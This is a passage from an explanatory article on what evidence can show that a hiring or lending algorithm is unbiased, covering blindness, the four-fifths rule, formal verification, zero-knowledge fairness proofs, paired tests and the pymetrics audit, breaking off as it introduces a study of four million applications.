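# Why it is hard to show that an algorithm is unbiased: the evidence needed to establish fair outcomes

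## What has to be shown, and the terms used

Algorithmic bias is an unfair difference in how software treats people or in how its use affects them. It matters most where organisations use software to screen, score or rank people for jobs, loans, public benefits or release on bail. In the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American lawyers and psychologists developed ways to test whether written exams and interviews selected people unfairly. Computer scientists took up the question in the 2010s, when many programs learned their rules from data. Showing that an algorithm is unbiased is a different task from finding bias, and the evidence needed depends on exactly what bias someone claims is absent.

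### Two claims about one tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that compares job applications with an employer's list of requirements and grades how well they match. The company might tell a customer that the tool does not use race, and also that it treats racial groups fairly in practice. These are different claims, although they can sound the same.

The first claim is about which parts of an application a program reads, what data its builders trained it on, and whether a change in an applicant's race could ever change the grade. In principle, someone with the code, the trained model and the training records could check all of that before anyone applied for a job. The second claim is about results in a population, which depend on who applies, what their applications contain, which grade an employer treats as good enough, and what recruiters do when they see an applicant's grade.

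Workday, a large American maker of personnel software, makes both kinds of statement in its post *Demystifying AI in Hiring*. The post says that the company's AI recruiting tools neither train on nor consider characteristics such as race, age or disability, and that there is "no evidence that the technology results in harm to protected groups". A rejected applicant named Mobley is suing Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies the allegations. According to Workday's *Trust by Design*, the case was still running in January 2026, and the court had dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and made no substantive findings against the company.

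### The system, its inputs and its results

A *decision system* is the software, its settings and the people who act on its output. Two employers who buy the same program but set different passing grades run different decision systems. Other writers draw similar boundaries. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses "algorithm" for a well-defined set of steps and "computer system" for the automated system in its human setting. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses "system" more broadly, for a whole process such as hiring at a company, whether or not any of it runs on a computer.

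Three terms that people often use interchangeably have distinct meanings here. The *output* is what the model returns. The *decision* is what someone, or an automatic rule, then does to the person being assessed. The *outcome* is what then happens to that person.

| Setting | Output | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A grade for the match | The recruiter offers an interview or turns the applicant down | The applicant gets the job and its wages, or keeps looking |
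| Lending | A predicted chance of default | The bank grants or refuses the loan | The applicant buys the house and keeps up the payments, falls behind, or goes without |
| Bail | A risk score | The judge releases or detains the defendant | The defendant keeps or loses a job, and returns to court or fails to |

In the Workday case, the line between output and decision is disputed. HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* describes one of the company's tools as reporting a match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Those ratings are outputs. Workday maintains that its AI makes no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If they had,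 there would be little difference between the tool's output and the decision.

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. A *proxy* is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, the law firm Fisher Phillips reports in *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit* that, in his complaint, Mobley says software could identify his race from his degree because he graduated from a historically Black college. An employer may have good reason to ask where an applicant studied, but the answer can still reveal the applicant's race.

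The *label* is the record used to check a program's prediction, such as repayment for a loan, rearrest for a bail decision or a supervisor's rating for a job. The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the predicted event occurs. If 20 in every 100 borrowers in one group default and 10 in every 100 in another, the base rates are 20 and 10 per cent.

An *audit* is a structured examination of a decision system against a stated criterion. The method is older than its use on software. In a 2004 experiment that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of invented résumés, identical except that one carried a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding one. The White-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to bring a callback. The criterion there was roughly *blindness*, the property that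 changing only the protected attribute never changes the output. (Roughly, because a name only signals race, and employers may read other things into it.)

Blindness is the natural way to make the first of the two claims precise, and a blind system may still hold data on race or sex. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a screening system that records each applicant's gender for statistical purposes, but in which gender never affects the screening. They also define a second property of process, *procedural regularity*, which means that every decision was made under the same announced rule. An employer that graded most applicants with the tool but accepted the chief executive's nephew without grading him would lack procedural regularity, even if the tool were blind. A system can have procedural regularity and still apply a bad rule, since the property concerns only whether the operator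 followed the rule consistently.

### Treatment, impact and the arithmetic of selection

American discrimination law has a separate concept for each of the two claims. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Clear examples are a program that takes points off applications from Black candidates and a recruiter who ignores good grades when the name on the application sounds Black.

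*Disparate impact* is an unjustified difference in results between groups under a rule that is neutral on its face. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted, treat a selection procedure that disadvantages a group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in another way that the law allows. An employer can validate a procedure by showing, for example, that it predicts job performance.

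To see whether there is a difference to justify, the agencies compare rates. Their method, which the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines sets out in steps, needs two formulas:

*Selection rate of a group = number selected from the group ÷ number of applicants from the group*

*Impact ratio of a group = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring tools, gives a simple example. One hundred men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance, so the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, in this case men. The ratio is therefore 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

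When there are more than two groups, each group's rate is still divided by the highest rate. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. The last three groups have impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75.

Some tools score applicants without selecting any, so there are no selections to count. For these tools, the New York rules instead use the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. That figure describes only the tool's outputs, so an employer who interviews just the top tenth of scorers may produce quite different ratios among the people it invites.

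The *four-fifths rule* is the usual test for these numbers. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, a difference in selection rates large enough to call for scrutiny. In the worked case, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if one fewer woman had advanced.

The EEOC explains that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The rule can mislead in either direction. In another of the agency's examples, nationwide figures show that a bar on applicants with arrest records would exclude 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90 and 96 per cent, so the ratio is about 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as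 likely to be excluded. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, below the threshold, but the agencies would draw no conclusion from four hires. The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review.

### Three strengths of evidence

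People who say that a system is unbiased may have very different things behind the statement.

The strongest evidence is a mathematical proof that covers every input. Kroll and colleagues describe how engineers can write an exact specification of what a program should do, together with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets it. Such a proof can establish an *invariant*, a fact that holds whatever data the program receives and whatever state it is in. For the hiring tool, an invariant might be that any two applications which differ only in the race field get the same grade. Testing cannot establish as much. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions allows 2³⁰ different applications, a little over a billion, and a tester who ran a million of them would have covered less than 0.1 per cent. A proof covers all of them, but it establishes only the invariant itself, so a proof about the race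 field would not show what the program does with the name of a college.

A statistical estimate uses a sample to infer a figure for the larger population, with a margin of error. If the 200 applicants in the worked case are a random sample of everyone who might apply, the best single estimate of the women's impact ratio is 0.8, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to about 1.09. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a serious disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. More applicants would narrow this range but never reduce it to a single figure. An advantage of estimates over proofs about code is that they can reflect the behaviour of recruiters and applicants as well as that of the program.

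The weakest evidence that an algorithm is unbiased is that no bias has been found, which would also be true if nobody had looked. Finding no bias of a given size is informative if the examination would almost certainly have detected one, but it means little if the examination would probably have missed it.

A significance test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that in the whole population 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women advance. An auditor who samples 100 of each and tests at the usual 5 per cent level will detect the difference only about three times in ten. The rest of the time, the auditor can truthfully report no statistically significant difference. The EEOC says it does not rely mainly on significance tests because, with small samples, they often fail to confirm even a large real gap.

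Reading code has the same weakness. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw in widely used internet software. The flaw came from a common programming error and went unnoticed for two years, even though anyone could inspect the code.

Published assurances often leave out what a reader would need to judge the search for bias. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor who wrote that a bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". As far as they could tell, the public version of that audit did not include the number of applicants in each group or show whether the calculations had left out applicants of unknown race or sex. Workday's statement that there is "no evidence" of harm also belongs to this third class. The company says that it devotes substantial resources to reducing such risks, and its statement may well rest on careful testing, but the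 same wording could also describe the result of a cursory check. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against treating even an outright pass on a test as a certificate of fairness, partly because there are several rival criteria of fairness and no single one is decisive.

### Two kinds of evidence

The evidence for all this is of two kinds. The first is information about the process: the source code, the trained model, the data its builders used, the list of inputs, the cut-off grades, the instructions to recruiters and the logs of what the program did. The source code alone may reveal little. Kroll and colleagues point out that in machine learning it shows the method of learning but not the rule the program learned from its data. Logs are ordinary files, so someone can rewrite them. Test runs on invented applications also count as information about the process, because they show how the program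 responds to inputs an examiner has chosen.

The other is a sample of decisions about real people. Each record should show the person's group, the output, the decision and, if anyone followed up, what happened afterwards. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should keep records that show the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. Employers with many applicants may keep only a sample, if it is "appropriate in terms of the applicant population and adequate in size". Even a sample that meets both conditions can have gaps. Some applicants do not give their race or sex, and an employer has no record of how well the people it turned away would have done the job.

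## Proving that the design does not discriminate

### Blindness as a formula

Suppose that a hiring tool's application form has a box for race. Write *a* for what the applicant puts in the box, *x* for everything else in the application, and *f* for the program, so that the applicant's grade is *f(x, a)*. The program is blind to race if:

*for every x and all values a and a′, f(x, a) = f(x, a′)*

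"Every *x*" means every application that anyone could submit, including those that nobody ever will, so whether the statement is true does not depend on who applies. A single pair of applications that differ only in the race box but receive different grades would refute it.

For the formula to be useful, *x* has to include everything else that can affect the grade. Kroll and colleagues point out that programs often use the time of day to generate random numbers, and that a line of code can behave quite differently with another version of the software library it relies on. Unless an examiner holds such things fixed, the same application could get two different grades for reasons unrelated to race.

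A builder can make blindness very easy to prove by having the program split each application on arrival. One module stores the answer about race for the employer's statistics, and another module, the scorer, receives only *x*. If the scorer computes *g(x)*, then *f(x, a) = g(x) = f(x, a′)*, because the score cannot depend on an answer the scorer never receives. This proof works whether the scorer is three lines of arithmetic or a neural network that nobody understands.

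It is harder to show that the real program has this structure. An examiner has to confirm that the scorer's inputs leave out the race box, that the scorer cannot fetch the answer from the statistics file, and that no later step adjusts the grade. The choice of programming language can help, because many languages sort data into types and restrict which types can go together. A programmer can give race a separate type that the scorer does not accept, and the computer will reject any code that passes race to the scorer.

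For systems that use the attribute in the calculation, Kroll and colleagues suggest having the software recompute each decision with the person's gender changed and confirm that the result is the same. With five racial categories instead of two genders, that would mean four extra runs per applicant. The check shows that *f(x, a) = f(x, a′)* for everyone the system has assessed, but not for every possible *x*. Neither approach changes what is in *x*, which may still include a zip code or the name of a college.

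### Reading a program and running it

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. Kroll and colleagues use *specification* for the full set of invariants that a program should have. For the hiring tool, the specification might include blindness, along with guarantees that every application gets a grade and that identical applications always get identical grades. Verification checks only whether the program meets its specification, so a verified program can still carry out a bad or unlawful policy.

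Without verification, even a program's author cannot reliably vouch for it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical radiation machine that went into use based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed it to deliver unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths.

An examiner can read a finished program's code or run it. Reading the code shows which inputs the program takes and where its behaviour branches, but not how it will interact with other software. Running it shows what happens to the inputs the examiner tried. The methods work better together because the code can show which other inputs a test result applies to. For example, if the program uses an applicant's years of experience only to check whether the figure is at least five, the examiner can test an application with three years and then with eight. The first result will hold for any figure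 below five, and the second for any figure of five or more, as long as the rest of the application stays the same.

However, no method of this kind can work for every program. In 1937 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Henry Rice later extended this result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

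No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it is blind to race, meaning that it never gives different grades to applications that differ only in race. Suppose a checker could do this. For any program P, we could write a scorer that first runs P to the end and then gives an extra point to white applicants. If P never finishes, the scorer never returns any grades, so it never returns unequal ones. If P does finish, the scorer discriminates. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

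The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but designers can still prove facts about individual programs. They can also choose a program that makes the proof easy, like the one that splits the application on arrival. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to build accountability in from the start, because observers can never be certain that a system has a property unless it was built to guarantee that property. Researchers have verified whole operating systems by designing them with proof in mind, and aircraft makers use similar methods. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues still considered fully verifying a program to be expensive work for specialists.

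A neural network of fixed size always finishes, so Turing's result does not rule out a proof, but finding one can take too long. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is NP-hard in general to determine whether a network's answer stays the same throughout a small region around one input. Every known method can therefore become impractically slow as networks grow. Leaving race out of the inputs avoids this problem, because the proof then does not require examining the inside of the network.

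### The visa lottery

A proof about a program helps an applicant only if that program made the decision. The operator may also have good reasons not to disclose the program, such as protecting a trade secret or preventing people from gaming the rules. Kroll and colleagues show how to address both problems by redesigning the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department awards 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States.

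In the existing lottery, a computer puts applicants from each region in random order, and the department takes as many from the top as a formula allows. It then screens the winners for eligibility. Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people. Winners may face reprisals from people who think the winners secretly helped American agencies. In the lottery for fiscal year 2012, the department initially announced incorrect results because of programming errors.

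Publishing everything would not settle the doubts. The software takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the draw and get the same list. Applicants also do not want the public to know that they applied. The department could publish record numbers instead of names, but then it could assign the winning numbers to its favourites afterwards.

The redesign relies on *cryptographic commitments*. To commit to a file, its owner adds a long secret random string and puts both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The owner then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the random string prevents people from checking guesses about its contents. The owner cannot feasibly find a different file that gives the same code. Later, the owner can reveal the file and the random string, and anyone can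 recompute the code to confirm that the file has not changed.

With this tool, the lottery would run as follows:

1. Long before the draw, the State Department publishes a commitment to its source code in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. It publishes commitments to the data in the applications.
3. It obtains a *seed*, a short random number from which the software calculates all the other random numbers it needs. The seed could combine a number from a public ceremony with one that the department published earlier. The department then cannot steer the draw, and the same seed always reproduces the same result.
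4. It runs the lottery and publishes the results, with a proof that the committed code, the committed applications and the seed produce exactly those results.
5. An oversight body opens the commitment to the code and checks that the code follows the statute.

The proof in the fourth step is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes three guarantees. An honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement. A dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Even a verifier who breaks the rules learns nothing except that the statement is true.

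Someone can check a calculation without seeing it, partly because a random test can expose wrong arithmetic. Suppose someone claims that a table of numbers *A* is the matrix product of two others, *B* and *C*. A checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *Ar* with *B(Cr)*, which takes far less work than multiplying *B* by *C*. If the claim is true, the two sides always match. If it is false, they rarely match, provided that the checker draws the numbers in *r* from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge systems run checks like this on committed values in disguised form, so the checker can see that the two sides match without seeing the values.

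The same tools can establish procedural regularity for a lender or an employer. The organisation commits to its rule, each person's data and each result, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives the result. If every proof refers to the same commitment to the rule, the same rule decided every case. The organisation can also prove blindness, for example by showing that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

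Commitments cannot show that the applications in the lottery came from real people. The department could add invented entries and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out is technically difficult and point to research on secure voting, where election officials face a similar problem.

### What each kind of access can establish

If nobody designed a system for proof, an examiner has to work with whatever the operator hands over.

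| Information | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Query access: the examiner submits applications and sees the grades | Whether the grade changes in the pairs tried; one change disproves blindness | What happens to untried applications, and why grades differ |
| Source code | Which fields the program reads and where it sends them; for a hand-written rule, the rule itself | For a learned model, the rule; for any program, the effect of settings and other software |
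| Training data and objective | Whose records the builders used, whether race was among the inputs, and what they trained the model to predict | What the model actually learned |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), with the code to run them | The exact function *f*, which the examiner can rerun and try to prove facts about | What data reaches the model in practice, and what recruiters do with the grades |
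| Decision logs | The input, model version and output that the operator recorded for each applicant | Whether the records are complete and unaltered |
| Version history | Which version was in use on a given date, and what changed between versions | Whether someone altered the live system without recording it |

An examiner can establish much more with the code, the weights and the logs together than with any one of them, because they can rerun every logged decision and check whether the program gives the recorded result. A mismatch would mean that the log is wrong or that something other than this program produced the output. Operators seldom grant that much access, although the hiring company pymetrics did let university researchers examine its source code.

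A firm under audit could show the auditor a different model from the one it deploys, with or without intending to deceive. Many American jurisdictions require officials to use certified voting software, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often run newer, uncertified versions to get added features or bug fixes. An audit's findings can be applied to real applicants only if there is evidence that the tested model is the one in use.

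A commitment to the weights can provide that tie, if each decision comes with a proof that the committed model made it. Such proofs are slow to produce for large models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the grades of 1,000 applicants one after another would take more than ten days. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. It proposes hardware attestation instead, in which a secure processor signs a statement of which model it ran.

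Attestation adds little to the running time, but everyone has to trust the maker of the processor. In *ZK-SR117*, a study of fair-lending checks at banks, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have broken the protections of such hardware several times. They consider the choice between the two methods a policy question that technical results cannot settle.

### Paired tests when the code is closed

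An outsider with no access to the code can look for violations of blindness by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, as in the 2004 résumé experiment. The method also works without written applications. Kroll and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Ian Ayres in which testers all used the same bargaining strategy to negotiate for new cars, and dealers gave women and members of minorities worse prices than white men.

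In terms of the formula, a paired test replaces "every *x*" with a sample of applications and *a* with a signal such as a name. If a program always gives the same grade to the same application, one pair with different grades proves that the signal affects its grades. Matching grades do not prove that the signal has no effect, because even if 1,000 randomly drawn pairs all match, up to about 0.3 per cent of all possible pairs could still differ. A recruiter might call one applicant and not the other because the phone rang at the wrong moment, so tests of employers compare averages over many applications.

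Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the largest American test of this kind, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the country's biggest companies. At each company they chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies in different counties and sent up to eight applications for each, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. They assigned the other characteristics at random and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant.

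Employers contacted applicants with Black names less often, by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the widest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. The economists identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly identify no more than about one in 20 of the companies it selects. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Finding no gap across the whole labour market therefore would not show that any particular employer did not discriminate.

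The experiment tested whole decision systems, so it cannot show where in a company a gap arose. An application may have passed through software, a recruiter or both before anyone made contact. Kroll and colleagues point out a similar limit in a 2015 experiment on online advertising. Changing the gender in a user's settings changed how often the user saw advertisements for well-paid jobs, but the experimenters could not identify the mechanism.

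Language models are easier to test because they score each résumé immediately, so the tester does not have to wait for a call. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five widely used models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, randomising the gender and race that each résumé suggested. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than comparable candidates. With a fixed pass mark, these gaps could change a candidate's chance of getting the job by roughly one to three percentage points.

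These gaps are small, but they clearly show that the models were not blind. Developers have since replaced all five models, so an employer choosing a tool today would need to repeat the test on the current version, using the employer's own instructions and résumés like those it receives.

### Proofs of fairness for secret models

A company can also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about a model's fairness without disclosing its weights. Some of these proofs concern a single applicant. FairProof, a system built by Yadav and colleagues, gives each person a certificate with a number, ε. The certificate guarantees that the model would have given the same answer whatever the person's protected attributes, even if the rest of the application had also differed by up to a distance of ε. At ε = 0, the guarantee would cover only changes to the protected attributes, with the rest of the application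 exactly as submitted. A larger ε is a stronger guarantee because it also covers slightly different applications.

For each combination of protected attributes, the model's owner measures how far the other inputs can move before the model's answer changes. The smallest of these distances is ε. The owner then proves that it calculated ε correctly for a model it has committed to, so that everyone can check they are dealing with the same model. On a standard set of German credit records, the system took about 1.17 minutes to produce each certificate. But the networks had only about a hundred parameters, and the time needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

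Zhong and colleagues have since analyzed networks of up to 2.9 million parameters in under six minutes. Their system draws one straight line above and one below the curve that each neuron computes, and carries these limits through the network layer by layer. This gives a bound on how far the output could move across all inputs near a given application, which are infinitely many and so can't be tested one by one. If the answer stays the same even at the bound, it stays the same for all of those inputs. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be too loose.

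The large networks in the speed tests recognised handwritten digits. Only one network, with hidden layers of eight and two neurons, came from research on fairness, and the researchers tested it once. They also timed a simpler version of the protocols that does not hide the weights, though they estimate that hiding them would add only a small constant factor. Still, the result suggests that a typical screening model is not necessarily too large for certificates of this kind.

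Other proofs compare groups, usually by the *demographic-parity gap*, the difference between two groups' selection rates. If 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women advance, the gap is 0.1. Unlike blindness, the gap depends on the applicants as well as the program. The same program can produce a gap of 0.1 with one set of applicants and no gap with another, so any proof about the gap has to refer to some data.

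In *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), the company first commits to its model and a set of test records. It then proves that the model produced the stated results, counts the members of each group and the favourable results among them, and proves that the gap between groups is below a public limit. These steps use committed values that the auditor cannot read. Since a company could pick flattering test records, a further stage checks the answers that real customers received. Each customer sends the auditor a commitment to the query and the answer. The company later proves that the gap was also small among those queries and that it used the certified model for nearly all of them. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the audit takes under ten seconds per query on average.

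That second check ties the evidence much more closely to the people the system affects. It still assumes that customers submit truthful information, that nobody invents customers, and that the company, the customers and the auditor do not collude.

A certificate from this system is also no evidence that its decisions are blind to group. The company brings the gap below the limit by setting a separate pass mark for each group. If the mark were 60 for men and 55 for women, a woman who scored 57 would pass, while a man with an identical application would fail. The system could then be proven to have a small gap between groups while violating *f(x, a) = f(x, a′)*.

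Zhang and colleagues try to avoid depending on a particular set of records. They calculate a limit on the gap from the model's weights and some summary statistics about the two groups. The idea is easiest to see with a simple weighted score:

*difference in average score = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight on an input and *δᵢ* is the difference between the groups' averages for that input. If each year of experience adds two points, and men average 1.5 more years than women, experience contributes three points to the gap. In a neural network the relationship is not a simple sum, so the method gives an upper limit instead of an exact figure. It also requires knowing how far individuals can differ from their group's average. The method produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

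The result holds for any population that fits the summary statistics, which Zhang and colleagues suggest taking from the census, so it is broader than a proof about one set of records. But applicants for a particular job may differ a great deal from the general population, and the proof cannot show whether the census figures describe them. Also, the limit applies only to average scores, not to the selection rates that an employer's cut-off produces.

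Uddin and colleagues tested the approach on real lending data. They divided 32,768 mortgage applications from 2022 into 32 batches and produced a proof for each batch in under four seconds. The gap they proved was within 0.0029 of the true gap in the larger set of records they had sampled from. They also found that their program had read a placeholder code in the data as a real number, which disrupted the proofs and distorted the gap. They corrected the problem and published their cleaning rules, which was sensible because a proof can show that the arithmetic is correct even when the data is wrong.

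The sample also needs protection, because a bank that chooses the records can choose ones that make it look fair. Uddin and colleagues have designed, but not yet built, a way to choose the records using public random numbers. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, have built a system for this purpose. The holder of the data commits to every record and registers the commitment with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a network that no single organisation controls publishes a random number, which determines which records the holder must reveal.

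The servers also accept only one commitment under each agreed name, which prevents the holder from drawing repeatedly and keeping the best result. Kroll and colleagues warned of the same trick in lotteries. If ten of 1,000 records are bad and the holder must reveal 100 drawn at random, all ten stay hidden about 35 per cent of the time. A holder who could secretly draw five times and keep the best result could hide all ten 88 per cent of the time.

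Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the committed records. If a bank leaves out its most troubling loan files before making the commitment, even a perfectly random sample of the rest cannot include them.

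## Why a fair design does not establish fair outcomes

### From the program to the population

A proof of blindness covers all the real applicants, but it shows only that none of their grades depends on the answer in the race box. It leaves open how many members of each group will pass. The argument that no such proof can settle this has three premises:

1. Whether a program is blind depends on the program alone, not on who applies.
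2. A group's selection rate depends on the program, the pass mark and what the group's applicants submit. If a blind program gives the grade *f(x)* and the pass mark is *t*, the rate is the share of the group's applications for which *f(x) ≥ t*.
3. The applicants, the pass mark and the use that people make of the output can all change while the program stays the same.

A selection rate can therefore change when the program does not, so no fact about the program alone can fix it.

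The impact ratio of almost any blind program depends on which applications each group submits. Suppose the program passes one possible application and fails another. If 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women submit the first, and everyone else submits the second, the impact ratio for women is 0.25. If half of each group submit the first, the ratio is 1. The exceptions are programs whose decisions do not depend on the application, such as one that passes everyone or draws lots.

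Real groups differ less than this, but they can still differ a great deal. A lender might approve every applicant with a credit score of 600 or more and never see anyone's race. Anyone who read that rule could confirm that it doesn't use race. If 60 per cent of one group's applicants and 30 per cent of another's reach 600, the impact ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. The other rows of the table use invented figures to show how the ratio could change while the code stays the same.

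| What changes | First group approved | Second group approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| A new branch attracts different applicants | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |
| The lender raises the cut-off to 680 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| The lender lowers the cut-off to 540 | 90% | 75% | 0.83 |

The lender may only want to avoid bad loans. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that creditors can produce adverse impact through neutral efforts to minimise credit risk. Someone defending the lender could add that the program did not create the gap, because the applicants already had their scores when they applied. That may be a good defence, but it relies on facts outside the code that a proof of blindness does not establish: that the score predicts repayment, that it does so about equally well for both groups, and that a cut-off of 600 is no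 higher than the lender needs.

Even if the program, the cut-off and the decisions stay fixed, the finding can depend on the population chosen for comparison. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) gives the example of a service in Brooklyn, for which the right reference population might be the borough or all of New York City. It reports that some legal claims have failed because they used too broad a population.

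### An audit of the code

Two studies of the hiring company pymetrics make it possible to test the argument on a real product. One examined the code that built the company's models, and the other examined the models' recommendations on about four million applications.

Founded in 2013, pymetrics screened job applicants with a core set of 12 online games drawn from psychological research. The games measured how each person played, and the company called these measurements traits. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had some of the client's current employees play the games and compared their results with those of a random sample of past players. Applicants who played like the employees got high scores.

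Before deploying a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias set" of past players who had stated their race and sex. The company retrained any model that broke the four-fifths rule on this set, and if no version passed, it deployed none. This testing went beyond blindness to race and sex, but it checked selection rates among past players instead of the people who would apply for the job. The company's promotional page *The average job receives 250 applications* describes the games as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

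In summer 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University audited this process. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports that the company gave the auditors its source code, internal manuals and eight of the working files in which its staff build models. One file was blank, and seven came from completed client projects. Only one of the seven came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on that one. They also watched an employee train, test and deploy a model, which let them confirm that the process matched the code they had read.

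Pymetrics paid for the audit through a contract with Northeastern University, which the auditors published. To protect their independence, the auditors took the money as a grant to the university, received all of it before they delivered their findings, and kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. These terms removed any financial reward for a particular answer, but the company still influenced the scope of the audit. The auditors agreed beforehand not to challenge its choice of the four-fifths rule, and not to examine combinations of groups such as Black women. Four pymetrics employees later joined them as co-authors of the peer-reviewed version, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

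They reported five findings:

1. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories.
2. The models did not train on race or sex, which appeared only in the bias set.
3. A dishonest client could not get a biased model past the tests. The auditors invented data for "current employees", including groups weighted towards white men, and the software either produced a model that passed or failed to produce one.
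4. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from deploying an untested model, but one data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second had to review it.
5. When a player's record had gaps, the company filled them with the median value. Black players had more gaps than others, but more accurate ways of filling them did not materially change the test results.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

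Their second finding is nearly that the design was blind to race and sex, but their data show why blindness was not enough. When they compared groups trait by trait, they found statistically significant differences in 18 to 33 per cent of the comparisons between racial groups and 30 to 47 per cent of those between men and women, depending on the test they used. The games included no questions about race or sex, but the way people played them revealed some information about both.

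The pass mark also mattered. The model that the auditors studied most closely met the four-fifths rule at pass marks up to 80 out of 100. An employer that set a higher pass mark could not have relied on that result.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their work. They assumed that the company had shown them representative material. Their conclusions applied only to the standard process as of summer 2020, and clients could ask for different traits, groups or fairness rules. They also could not establish that the bias set resembled the applicants for any given job, because it contained only people who had chosen to answer a survey about their race and sex, and who had played the games because of the kinds of jobs that earlier clients had offered. They found the company's evidence that the set was fairly diverse somewhat reassuring. They thought the company's further safeguard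 of retesting deployed models on real applicants was reasonable, but they did not audit it.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined what the models recommended for real applicants. The data cover 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block or alter the findings.

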